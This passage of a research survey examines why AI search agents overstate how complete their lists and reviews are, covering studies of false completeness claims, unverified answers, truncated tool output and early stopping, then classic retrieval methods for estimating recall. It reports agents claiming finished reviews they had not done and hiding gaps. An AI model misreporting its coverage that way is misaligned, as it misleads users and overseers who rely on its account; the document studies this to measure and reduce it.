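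The ceiling comes partly from using one margin for errors in both directions. A stopping rule only has to guard against overestimates, so the evaluator could count underestimates as zero error when calibrating the margin. This would not widen the margin, and it might make it much narrower for a model like GPT-4o-mini, which tends to guess low near the end. Kim and colleagues do not report this version.

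Even a low target may be less safe than the 90% suggests. The guarantee is an average over all states, but an agent stops when its estimate is unusually high, which is when it is most likely to be an overestimate. Kim and colleagues have not tried the rule in live searches, and they note that errors may compound across steps. The half-width also depends on the kind of task. In Xie's baseline, the agent claimed 100% when its recall was 15.9%, and the best Wikipedia half-width would have put the bottom of its interval at 62%. An evaluator would have to calibrate on enumeration tasks with good gold lists, which are scarce for the open populations where users most need a reliable estimate.

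### False claims when the total is available

Agents in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues could count the files, so they did not need to estimate a total. Each review covered between 100 and 519 files, and all the material fitted within the proprietary models' context windows. The team also used a generous criterion, counting a file as read if a single line unique to it reached the agent's context. Agents were also asked in the prompt to report how they had scoped the review, which gave them a chance to admit any gaps.

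Even so, agents disclosed the gap in only about a fifth of incomplete reviews. Whether they claimed a complete review depended little on how much they had read. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material made the claim about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. One would expect this pattern if agents report completion by habit, without estimating their coverage.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, such as an endpoint in a payments service that checked permission for only the first account in a batch. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but they warned their users that the review was incomplete.

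In a further experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents do better when they share out the work. They told six models either to delegate parts of the review to subagents, which are copies of the model that each handle one part, or to do the whole review themselves.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files read | 86.9% | 97.3% |
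| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that misled the reader | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |

Misleading reviews here are incomplete reviews in which the agent either falsely claimed completeness or didn't mention the gap. Delegation reduced their number by about a third because more reviews were complete. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was less likely to say so.

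These figures measure how often agents misreport coverage, but give little information about the size or direction of their errors. An agent that skipped one file out of 519 and claimed to have read them all gets the same label as one that skipped 400. An agent that read every file but said it had probably missed some would not be marked wrong, so the scoring can detect only overstated coverage. The rates may also be unusually high. The team built five scenarios that required thorough reading, because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and developed them mainly by testing against Claude Opus.

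An agent enumerating items may give an inaccurate report even when the total is available. Agents that work with a company's files may not know the total, because access controls may hide some relevant files. Tallam (2026) points out in *Partial Evidence Bench* that even when these controls work correctly, the system can still produce an answer that appears complete.

### Conditions the agent never confirmed

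Agents can also finish too early when the question itself lists everything they have to check. Suppose a user asks for a singer who meets four conditions. An agent finds one who meets two of them, never checks the other two, and answers with that singer's name. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this illusory completion in *When Is Enough Not Enough?* They studied it on 215 questions from existing benchmarks, each with at least three separate conditions.

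The Epistemic Ledger method compares what an agent has evidence for with what it appears to believe. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, reads the agent's log step by step. For each possible answer and each condition, it records whether the search results support the condition, contradict it or leave it open, and whether the agent affirms it, denies it or doesn't address it. An answer is underverified if the evidence leaves at least one condition unsupported. Human reviewers who checked the model's verdicts agreed with 93% of them.

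The most accurate of the unmodified agents, Tongyi DeepResearch, got 56.7% of the questions right, but 52.1% of its answers were underverified. About a third of its correct answers lacked evidence for at least one condition, so scoring only the final answers would have missed the problem. A larger model did not necessarily verify more. With ReAct, a simple method that alternates reasoning with tool use, GPT-oss-120b was slightly more accurate than GPT-oss-20b, but 76.3% of its answers were underverified, compared with 62.8% for the smaller model.

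Ko and colleagues sort the failures into four overlapping patterns. An agent may assert that a condition holds without evidence, overlook evidence against it, repeat searches that add nothing, or stop without ever addressing the condition. For Tongyi DeepResearch, repeated, unproductive searches appeared in 40% of cases, stopping early in 33%, and unsupported assertion in 20%. These rates measure missing evidence more reliably than mistaken belief. An agent that never addressed a condition may have forgotten it rather than held a false belief about it, and the method also counts an answer as underverified if the model knew the fact from training and saw no need to search.

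Showing ReAct with GPT-oss-120b a running record of which conditions had support reduced its underverified answers from 76.3% to 49.8% and raised its accuracy from 39.1% to 50.7%. Forcing it to keep searching reduced underverified answers to 52.9%, but accuracy reached only 41.3%. The agent then took an average of 70.5 turns instead of 43.8 and considered fewer new candidates per turn, which suggests that it spent much of the extra time on answers it already had. The record barely helped Tongyi DeepResearch, whose underverified answers fell from 52.1% to 51.4%.

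In an enumeration task, this kind of record could raise precision by helping an agent check that each listed item belongs. It could also show which years or regions the agent had not yet searched. But it can't include an item the agent has never come across. The questions in this study came with a complete list of conditions, whereas an open-ended request for every item gives the agent no comparable list.

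### Which way agents err

Of these three studies, only SeekerGym could have detected errors in both directions. Its results mostly support the idea that agents underestimate totals, since an agent that overestimates the share of passages it has found is underestimating how many exist. The clearest exception is GPT-4o-mini, which gave low estimates of its completeness near the end. The other two studies were designed to find unsupported claims of completeness, so they can show that such claims are common but not that the opposite error is rare. Overclaiming depends on the tools as well as the model. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, clearer wording of tool output cut unsupported claims of completeness from 62% of answers to none.

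Models also leave items out when they write a list without searching. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that models could judge well whether a given item belonged to a set, and could state the rule behind the set almost perfectly, yet failed to list all its members in one pass. The main error was omission, which is harder to catch than a wrong entry because a reader has to repeat the enumeration to find what is missing. The short lists do not show whether the models also believed the sets were small.

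In Xie's graphics-card experiments, agents both underestimated and overestimated totals. In one Claude Opus run, the checking agent put the total at 254, but the collecting agent had 299 legitimate records. The checking agent had expected 15 GeForce FX models and 9 GeForce 8 models, but the catalogue turned out to have 25 and 15. Other runs produced totals that Xie considers too high because of duplicates. Agents may guess low when they rely on the products they can recall, and high when they count records without merging duplicates. If so, evaluators should record how an agent arrived at its total along with the number.

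### Whether newer models would do better

The six SeekerGym models are all older or smaller than current frontier systems, partly because Kim and colleagues wanted to limit costs. The evidence on newer models is indirect. Some of it concerns calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average mismatch fell from about 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was 7 points for Claude Opus 4.6, close to a human tester's 5.

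That improvement may not carry over to long searches. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a frontier model that was more accurate than a 32-billion-parameter model on the same questions but had about twice the calibration error (0.248 against 0.125). Confidence was also too high in the last quarter of a task, when an agent has to decide whether to stop. Confidence in individual answers also doesn't measure completeness. An agent can be justifiably 99% sure of each of the 100 items it lists and still have missed 530 others.

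Smyth and colleagues tested how recent frontier models report incomplete reviews, but not how well they estimate a total. More capable models from the same company were no more likely to disclose that a review was incomplete. OpenAI had earlier reported that it reduced false claims by its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

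## Why partial search results look complete

An agent trying to list every item of some kind usually learns about the population only from its tools' output. When that output omits the total, a partial list can look complete even to an agent that reads carefully. Researchers have tested some parts of this explanation experimentally, while others rest on search logs or conjecture.

### Tool output that omits the total

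The strongest evidence comes from *Who Verifies the Tools?*, William Jeffries's study of a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search its historical archive. One of the assistant's tools searches by date, fetches at most 20 documents and prints the number it fetched. For 1920 it printed "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. An agent that listed those 20 would have a recall of 0.4%, and nothing in the output would show that documents were missing. Ninety different years had more matches than the tool could return.

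Jeffries gave three models the same search results in two wordings. The original wording reported only the number of documents fetched, while the repaired wording began "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents" and warned that the page was not exhaustive. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered eight questions five times per wording, for 120 answers per wording. Unsupported claims about completeness appeared in 74 answers (62%) with the original wording and in none with the repaired wording. Since only the wording changed, the experiment shows that the wording of tool output can cause such claims.

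Another of the assistant's tools scanned only the first million characters of each text, but when it found nothing, it printed that it had searched the full text. All 120 answers based on that output overclaimed, compared with 9 after the repair. Even with better wording, agents gave the wrong kind of number in 94% of answers when the tool printed a document's number and the user wanted the number of a page scan.

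Jeffries also tested whether a second model would catch the error. He wrote ten false answers about totals, such as one stating that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920, and asked three models whether the tool output supported each one. All three models accepted all ten answers when the output had its original wording and rejected all ten when it had the repaired wording. These separate checkers made the same mistake as the agent because they read the same text, whereas Xie blames denominator blindness on agents grading their own work.

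In a further test, Jeffries gave checkers 46 false answers that agents had written, with two checkers judging each answer. When the checkers saw only the tool output and judged whether it supported the answer, they accepted the false answers 96% of the time. This fell to 61% when they were also given the missing facts, and to zero when they were given those facts and asked whether the answer was correct. So a checker needs outside information and a question that lets it use that information.

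The repaired wording contained instructions as well as facts, such as an instruction not to report that a term was absent from the truncated texts. Jeffries therefore can't say how much of the improvement came from disclosure alone. The 62% also doesn't estimate how often agents make this error in ordinary use, because Jeffries chose cases he knew to be misleading and the agents had to answer from one tool result, whereas a deployed agent could search again.

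### What agents do with a count

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, varied what a search disclosed without adding such instructions, though on a different kind of task. In one example, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and two reservations match. The agent should find out which one the user means before acting. The table shows how often agents acted without doing so.

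| What the search returns | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The same, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The same, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

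Many of the earlier agents ignored a count shown in the search results. Most could report the count when asked separately, yet most of those still acted on the partial result in at least a quarter of runs. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra opened the second record every time the search included it in the count. More reasoning also helped an older model, gpt-oss-120b, which opened the second record in under 10% of runs at low effort and over 90% at high effort. So a disclosed total now seems to help the best models, but they still act on a partial result when nothing marks it as partial.

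Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can avoid this by reasoning harder. Their proof concerns actions, but the argument also covers claims. Write T for the text the agent reads, N for the number of items that exist, and C for a claim of completeness. Adding up over every possible text,

P(C | N) = Σ P(C | T) × P(T | N).

If the tools print the same text with the same probabilities whether 20 or 4,772 items exist, the agent will claim completeness equally often in both cases. It can become more cautious in general, but it can't limit that caution to cases where items are missing. The newest models became more cautious when they saw the note that other records might match, and they rarely acted even when only one record existed.

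An agent can sometimes tell that search results have been capped. If searches for three neighboring years each return exactly 20 documents, the repeated round number suggests a limit, which the agent could test by searching month by month.

### Ranking and result pages

Sometimes the tool can return every item, but the agent never requests the later pages. *Agents Don't Paginate* (Petrova, Mazniak and State, 2026) examined logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as project trackers. It found no case in which an agent asked for the second part of a response that had been split because it exceeded the agent's length limit.

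This is consistent with agents mistaking the first page for the whole result, but doesn't prove that they do, because a coding agent often needs only one file and has no reason to continue if the first part contains it. The team also did not confirm the finding in other organizations' logs. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, where the second record was one call away, the newest models always fetched it.

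An agent that opens every page will still miss items that its query cannot match. Petrova and colleagues simulated a coding agent's keyword search on 500 programming tasks, and the search missed the file that needed changing in 221 of them. An agent's reachable set is the part of the population that its tools can return for the queries it is likely to make. An agent can find everything in this set and still miss much of the population. The same problem affects statistical estimates based on overlapping searches.

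The best experimental evidence about ranking comes from *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson et al., 2026), which asked agents to buy the one product in a simulated online shop that best met a user's criteria. The largest shops had 2,112 products across 88 result pages, and the best product was never on the first page of the default order. GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of runs when the shops presented products neutrally. When the shops favored other products through ranking, sponsored slots and six other sales techniques, it bought the best product in none of 50 runs. In each of those runs it stopped on page 1, which shows 24 products, or 1.1% of the catalog.

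Li and colleagues call this *premature search closure*. The agent could have sorted or filtered the products, its success under neutral presentation shows it could find items beyond the first page, and no run reached the limit of 250 steps. The experiment therefore shows that presentation can make a capable agent stop early, but not which of the eight techniques was responsible, because they all changed together.

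In tests in smaller shops, sponsored placement alone reduced the share of best purchases from 100% to 63.3%, and preferential ranking alone reduced it to 75.0%. In another test, moving a single inferior product into a sponsored slot increased visits to its page from 45 to all 60 runs, and purchases from 0 to 48. Prominence affected how the agent judged the product as well as how likely the agent was to see it.

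Shopping differs from enumeration because a buyer can reasonably settle for one good product, so an agent asked for a full list might open more pages. These agents also didn't have to say how many products existed, so applying the results to denominator blindness is conjecture. One finding from the team's review of 200 runs does apply to enumeration. Agents often said they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so saying so was poor evidence of a thorough search.

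Li and colleagues gave the agents an optional tool that required them to justify calling the search complete, based on what they had seen in the shop. In the largest shops, this alone raised the share of runs in which the agent made the best purchase from zero to 66.7%. When the prompt instead advised agents to search broadly and verify before buying, the share was only 13.3% (2 of 15 runs). The sample is small, but the difference suggests that the agents needed a definite point at which to check their coverage.

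Limits on searching may also explain some low recall. *ScholarQuest* (2026), a benchmark for agents that find academic papers, reports that average recall fell as the number of qualifying papers grew. The best agent, PaperScout, found 40.5% when 5 to 25 papers qualified and 27.8% when 151 to 200 did. At the midpoints of those ranges, it would have found about 6 and 49 papers, so a fixed cap on results can't be the whole explanation.

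### When similar queries return the same items

Agents can also mistake repetition for completeness. If several queries return only items the agent has already found, there may be no more to find, or the queries may be too similar to reach the rest (*false saturation*).

Suppose 400 companies meet a user's condition and the search tool returns 40 results per query. An agent tries ten wordings of the same request, and each returns the same 40 companies. If each query had instead returned a random 40 of the 400, the expected number of different companies after n queries would be 400 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

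| Queries made | Companies found, similar queries | Companies found, random samples (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 76 |
| 5 | 40 | 164 |
| 10 | 40 | 261 |

After ten similar queries, the agent has found 40 of the 400 companies, a recall of 10%. If it claims 100% coverage, its recall gap is 90 percentage points and its implied denominator is 40. Its search log would look the same if only 40 companies existed.

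How much the repetition should persuade the agent depends on the queries. Suppose it starts out thinking that totals of 40 and 400 are equally likely. Write s for the probability that the ten queries would return the same 40 companies even if 400 existed. If only 40 exist and the tool returns them all, repetition is certain. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the total is 40 is now

1 ÷ (1 + s).

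For ten near-copies of one query, s might be 0.9, and the probability that the total is 40 rises only from 50% to 53%. The nine repeats add very little evidence, even though they look like nine confirmations. If the queries covered different countries, industries and languages, s might be 0.01, and the probability would rise to 99%. One new valid company from an eleventh query would rule out a total of 40.

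Some systems build this mistake into their stopping rules. *Seek* (2026) describes a retrieval system that stops when its top results are the same in two successive rounds, a condition it calls "coverage saturation". In the example, that rule would end the search after the second query, with 360 companies still missing. The rule makes more sense for the system's own purpose of ranking relevant documents, because unchanged top results may be good enough for that.

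The conditions for false saturation are common in search logs. In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,482 runs of Tongyi DeepResearch. Consecutive queries had an average similarity of 0.657, where 1 means the closest possible meaning, compared with 0.237 for queries from different runs. All ten results of the first search were new. The average number of new results fell to 7.6 in the second search, 6.6 in the third, and 3.9 from the eighth onward.

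Of the documents the agent had already opened, 54.9% appeared again in a later search, and 70.1% of those reappearances were among the top three results. The search engine ranked results without accounting for what the agent had read, so the top results often added little new information.

Repeating nearly the same query was also the clearest behavioral predictor of a wrong answer in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026). *MemMA* (2026), which concerns agents that search their own stored memories, gives an example. An agent was asked when someone went to a museum. It rewrote its query five times without identifying what was missing, and the results drifted toward parks, beaches and camping. But difficult questions could cause both the repeated queries and the wrong answers.

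These observations are consistent with false saturation, but none shows that an agent inferred a smaller total because results repeated. To test this directly, researchers could show agents the same 40 companies either once or ten times, in results from either similar or varied queries, and ask how many such companies exist in total.

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, in which models used a limited number of queries to look for a high score in hidden landscapes and trees, rather than to list items. The models often stayed near an early find. On one tree task, GPT-5's score was 62% of a simple exploration program's when both had 36 queries, and 79% when both had 60. Splitting the same number of queries among several separate attempts improved the models' results, even though the team proved that an ideal searcher could not gain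 from this. Separate attempts might also help an agent find missing list items, but the experiment did not test that.

### Whether agents stop because of the evidence

Repetition can mislead an agent into stopping only if the agent bases that decision on what its searches return. Experiments on question answering suggest that agents often don't. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required two facts, along with a search tool that sometimes returned paragraphs from unrelated questions. The agents had eight actions. At each step, the researchers also asked the model, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether the latest result was useful.

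When the tool failed throughout, all seven agents judged 97–100% of its results useless. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions (Qwen3-8B on 1 of 292). These five mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions, although some could have answered from memory. When made to answer at that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions.

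Useless results and elapsed time increase together, so a count of late stops would not show which one the agents were responding to. Zhang and colleagues instead compared runs at the same step. They took the probability of stopping when every result so far had been useless, and subtracted the probability of stopping when the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. If accumulating useless results led agents to stop, the difference should be positive. For the four general-purpose open models, it ranged from −0.11 to −0.02.

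The team then tried several ways to make the models act on their judgment. When the smaller models were told how many actions they had, they answered at the deadline, and they still did so when the limit doubled from eight to sixteen. Showing them a running count of useless results did not make them use that count to decide when to stop. The only method that made every model stop according to the evidence was having the surrounding software force an answer after five useless results in a row, which raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success from 50.1% to 59.8%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly followed the evidence without help.

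These agents searched for too long, the opposite of stopping with a short list. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) found both problems in agents built on the same family of models. A version with three billion parameters used its whole search budget on 78–88% of questions. A seven-billion-parameter version nearly always stopped by itself, but on 51–79% of questions it stopped before a checking model had found support for every fact the question required.

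Roh and Han then made the larger agent continue on 511 questions where it had stopped too soon. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 16.2% to 32.3%, so more searching could correct some of the errors caused by stopping early. However, as in the study by Ko and colleagues, the checker had advance information about what to look for.

Together, the experiments show that, for questions with one answer, an agent's decision to stop can be largely disconnected from its own assessment of the results. If this also holds for enumeration, users cannot conclude that new items had become scarce just because the agent stopped. They would need to see the log, with the number of new items from each query and some indication of how different the queries were.

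Checking whether the evidence supports an answer would not solve this. In *Harness-Search* (2026), a separate model must approve each attempt to stop. That model drafts an answer from the collected evidence and checks whether the answer is complete, supported and coherent. If the answer listed 40 of 400 companies and each was well supported, the checker would not detect the missing 360 without other information suggesting that more exist.

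### Rare items and training rewards

An agent can even leave out an item it has already found. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) grouped the passages that research agents retrieved by topic and compared the groups they used with those they ignored. The groups Gemini used averaged 4.0 passages and those it ignored averaged 2.5, and the other agents showed the same tendency. This suggests that agents treat repetition as a sign of importance, although important facts may simply appear in more places. In an enumeration task, though, a company mentioned on one page belongs on the list as much as one mentioned on fifty.

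In *SPADER*, Shi, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that training encourages agents to settle for prominent items, because ordinary rewards give the same credit for an easy find as for a rare one. They trained two small models with a reward that was larger when fewer parallel attempts had found the same item. The table shows recall on QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many answers.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
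|---|---|---|
| None, searching step by step | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| Final-answer reward, GRPO method | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| Final-answer reward, PPO method | 25.3% | 25.6% |
| Extra reward for rare finds | 34.0% | 31.2% |

Training with the extra reward for rare items gave the best recall, but Shi and colleagues also changed how they assigned credit to individual search steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect. It also doesn't show that ordinary rewards cause short lists, since recall rose in three of the four cases with a final-answer reward and fell only slightly in the other.

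Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, tested single-answer training more directly, on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B to give a single diagnosis and another to give a set of three. When both had to give three, the version trained on sets scored 0.79 for coverage and the single-answer version 0.67. The model scored 0.31 before either kind of training, so single-answer training also improved coverage, though by less.

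The medical experiment involved no searching, and neither team asked its models how many correct answers existed. These results support rewarding agents for finding more of the answers, but it is still conjecture that training makes agents underestimate the total.

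## How document retrieval estimates what a search missed

In the 1980s, lawyers using a document search system made much the same mistake that agents make now. They believed they had found at least three quarters of the documents relevant to their case, but on average they had found about a fifth. Researchers discovered the error by sampling the documents that the searches had not retrieved. Later researchers used such samples to estimate recall, the share of relevant documents found, and to set rules for when to stop searching.

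### The lawyers and the missing documents

In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for combinations of words. The collection had just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, from the defense of a large corporate lawsuit. The two principal defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals turned them into queries. The lawyers graded the documents that came back and could have the queries revised as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer declared in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning that the lawyer believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

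Blair and Maron then measured recall and precision for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79.0%. Recall averaged 20.0% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%.

The 75% was a minimum the lawyers set in advance, not an estimate for each search, so their exact beliefs are unknown. But a lawyer who was satisfied with a search that had 20% recall overestimated its recall by at least 55 percentage points. Suppose 200 documents were relevant and the search found 40. A lawyer who believed those 40 were more than 75% of the total would have put the total at no more than 53, about a quarter of the true number.

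Recall was hard to measure because, as Blair explains in *STAIRS Redux* (1996), most searches had only 100 to 200 relevant documents, or 0.25–0.5% of the collection. A random sample of manageable size would contain almost none of them. He and Maron therefore sampled from the places where missed documents were most likely to be. If a successful query had required four terms, they looked at documents that contained three but not the fourth, then tried other combinations and added synonyms. Four terms give 14 such sets, which don't overlap with each other or with the original results. The lawyers graded the samples without knowing that these documents had not come from their own searches.

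Blair and Maron did not count any relevant documents outside those sets, so the 20% is a maximum. They wrote that they might not have found even half of the missed documents. If they found exactly half, average recall was about 11%.

The searches failed mainly because nobody could predict the words the documents used. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but people who might have been to blame for it wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". For another request, the paralegals used three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. A device the lawyers knew as "trap correction" appeared elsewhere under four other names. The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing them and stopped only because they ran out of time.

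The lawyers couldn't see any of this, and they saw a steady supply of useful documents. Blair connects their confidence to the "fallacy of abundance", the information scientist Don Swanson's 1960 term for the illusion that little remains hidden once you have found a lot on a subject. Blair and Maron also checked whether the lawyers were mistaking high precision for high recall. Searches that satisfied a lawyer at the first attempt had a precision of 85.4%, against 79.0% overall. The difference was not statistically significant, so their data don't establish this explanation, though it is plausible.

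In the best-known reply, *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, the computer scientist Gerard Salton (1986) accepted the figures but rejected the conclusion that people should index documents by hand, because Blair and Maron had not tested a hand-indexed system. He pointed to an evaluation of Medlars, a professionally indexed medical database of over 700,000 documents. Searches with 80% precision had 19% recall, almost the same as in the STAIRS test. Broader searches raised recall to 89%, but precision fell to 20%, and users had to look through 500 to 600 documents.

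Salton called the STAIRS results "a high order of retrieval effectiveness". That may be a fair judgment of the software, but the lawyers overestimated their recall whether or not another system would have done better. If such recall was typical, other searchers may have overestimated theirs too.

### Sampling what the search left behind

If a collection is small enough, or contains enough relevant documents, an evaluator can draw a random sample, called an elusion sample, from all the documents the search did not retrieve. Elusion is the share of these unretrieved documents that are relevant. It resembles precision, which is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant.

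Suppose a collection has 100,000 documents. A search retrieves 1,000, of which 800 are relevant, so its precision is 80%. An evaluator draws 2,000 documents at random from the other 99,000 and finds 10 relevant ones. The estimates are then:

- elusion = 10 ÷ 2,000 = 0.5%
- missed documents = 0.5% × 99,000 = 495
- recall = 800 ÷ (800 + 495) = 61.8%

The estimate is rough because the sample contained only 10 relevant documents. The exact 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%, which corresponds to about 240 to 910 missed documents. Recall could therefore be from 47% to 77%.

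An elusion of 0.5% can still mean low recall. Recall depends on how many relevant documents the search found and how many it missed, and a tiny share of a very large remainder can be many documents. If the search had found only 50 relevant documents, the recall estimated from the same sample would be 9%.

Now suppose the 2,000 sampled documents include no relevant ones. It would be natural to conclude that the search missed nothing, but the sample doesn't show that. If a share p of the remaining documents is relevant, the chance that n random draws contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

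p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 2,000 draws, the upper limit is 0.15%, or about 149 of the 99,000 documents. With 95% confidence, the search missed at most 149 relevant documents, so its recall is at least 84%.

The limit is much weaker when relevant documents are rare. As a control, Blair and Maron sampled the whole STAIRS collection at random and found no missed relevant documents, although their targeted samples had turned up many. These results are consistent, because even a random sample of 500 documents with no relevant ones could still have left up to 240 missed in a collection of 40,000. That is more than the total number of relevant documents for most of the requests.

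### Why checking the list is not enough

Checking the retrieved documents, however carefully, can't replace sampling the unretrieved ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. A procedure that uses relevance judgments only for the retrieved documents would have the same evidence even if every unretrieved document were relevant, so it can't rule that out. Without assumptions about the unretrieved documents, its only safe upper limit on the number of relevant documents missed is the total number unretrieved. A second model that checks an agent's list item by item has the same limitation.

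The same paper shows that no other test would require far fewer inspections. To certify that a search missed fewer than m of N unretrieved documents, when it in fact missed none, an evaluator has to inspect a number of them roughly proportional to N ÷ m. Halving m therefore roughly doubles the number of inspections. This holds even if the evaluator can judge every retrieved document and choose each new document based on the earlier ones.

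The guarantees also require that the labels are correct and that the evaluator settles the search and the test before looking at the sample. People often search until they think they have finished, draw a sample, and resume searching if it contains anything relevant. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, warn that this favors lucky samples, because the process ends the first time a sample looks good. If an inadequate search has a 5% chance of passing each test and never improves, its chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests is about 40%.

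### Stopping when the finds dry up

In technology-assisted review, software ranks documents, and people read them from the top and judge their relevance. The software uses each judgment to rerank the rest. Lawyers use this to find evidence in company files, and medical researchers use it to find studies for systematic reviews, which aim to cover all the evidence on a question. Both groups need to know when they can stop reading.

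The most direct approach is to estimate the total first. *When to stop reviewing*, an article about the screening tool ASReview, describes a reviewer who reads 100 random documents out of 10,000, finds 5 relevant ones, and therefore plans to stop after finding 500. The article notes that small samples make this estimate imprecise. Finding 5 relevant documents in 100 is compatible with a total between about 160 and 1,130. If the true total is 300, the reviewer will read all 10,000 documents without reaching 500, and if it is 1,000, the reviewer will stop after finding only half of the relevant documents.

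An unbiased estimate of the denominator can still make a poor stopping rule, even when it comes from a larger sample. In *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) considered a set of 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, and an initial sample of 1,000. They calculated that a reviewer aiming for 95% recall would stop before reaching that target 48% of the time and would screen every document 29% of the time. The reviewer would reach the target and save some work in the remaining 23% of cases.

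Other rules use the rate of new finds. The simplest is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row. *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2016) introduced a more careful version, the knee method, which plots the relevant documents found against the documents read. If the ranking is good, the curve climbs steeply and then flattens at a bend called the knee. The reviewer stops when the slope before the knee is at least six times the slope after it. The required ratio is higher, up to 156, when fewer than 150 relevant documents have been found, because a few documents could otherwise create a false bend.

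The knee method has no mathematical guarantee. It assumes that the software ranks documents likely to be relevant above the others, so that a flat curve means few remain. If the software has learned to recognize only one kind of relevant document, the curve could flatten when that kind runs out, even though other kinds remain. Agents face the same problem when similar queries keep returning the same items.

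The method still did well in tests. Cormack and Grossman ran it on 555 topics with existing relevance labels and counted a search as successful if its recall reached 70%. They compared it with their target method, which does have a proof. The table shows results for four of their eight test collections.

| Collection | Topics | Target method: successes | Target method: documents read | Knee method: successes | Knee method: documents read |
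|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, forums and local news | 30 | 100% | 44,079 | 93% | 5,244 |
| Reuters news categories | 103 | 96% | 83,412 | 99% | 60,645 |
| Robust 2004, a standard retrieval test | 249 | 89% | 169,907 | 100% | 7,575 |
| A governor's emails | 4 | 100% | 119,644 | 100% | 172,774 |

The knee method saved the most work when relevant documents were rare. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) later proposed a rule that fits a statistical model during the review to estimate the total number of relevant documents. Of the rules tested, it had the lowest overall cost when the recall target was low, and about the same cost as the knee method when the target was high.

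### Hiding a sample from the searcher

In the target method, someone reads random documents before the search begins until they find ten relevant ones, and records them without telling the searcher. The search then continues until it has found all ten. If it had found only 70% of the relevant documents, the chance that these included all ten would be 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Cormack and Grossman can therefore guarantee at least 70% recall with 95% reliability. Ten documents are in fact enough to guarantee 74% recall at that reliability.

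The proof works for any search method, good or bad, as long as the search doesn't depend on the hidden documents. But in the Robust 2004 collection, the method reached 70% on only 89% of the 249 topics. That is about 27 failures, and the proof allows for about 12. The excess is too large to be chance, so the test probably departed from the proof's assumptions.

Most of the work is in finding relevant documents that the search missed. If 1% of the collection is relevant, it takes about 1,000 random documents to find ten relevant ones. If 0.1% is relevant, it takes about 10,000.

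Lewis and colleagues extended the idea to any recall target and sample size. Their rule hides r relevant documents and stops the search when it has found j of them. For a recall target t, j is the smallest number that satisfies

Σ C(r, k) tᵏ (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 0.95, summing k from 0 to j − 1.

The left side is the probability that a search with recall t has found fewer than j of the hidden documents. A search that has just reached the target will therefore have found j or more at most 5% of the time. The table gives the stopping points for a target of 80%, and the point at which a reviewer would stop if they only waited to find 80% of the hidden documents.

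| Hidden relevant documents | Stop after finding, for 95% confidence | Stop after finding 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 12 |
| 22 | 21 | 18 |
| 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 158 | 135 | 127 |
| 457 | 380 | 366 |

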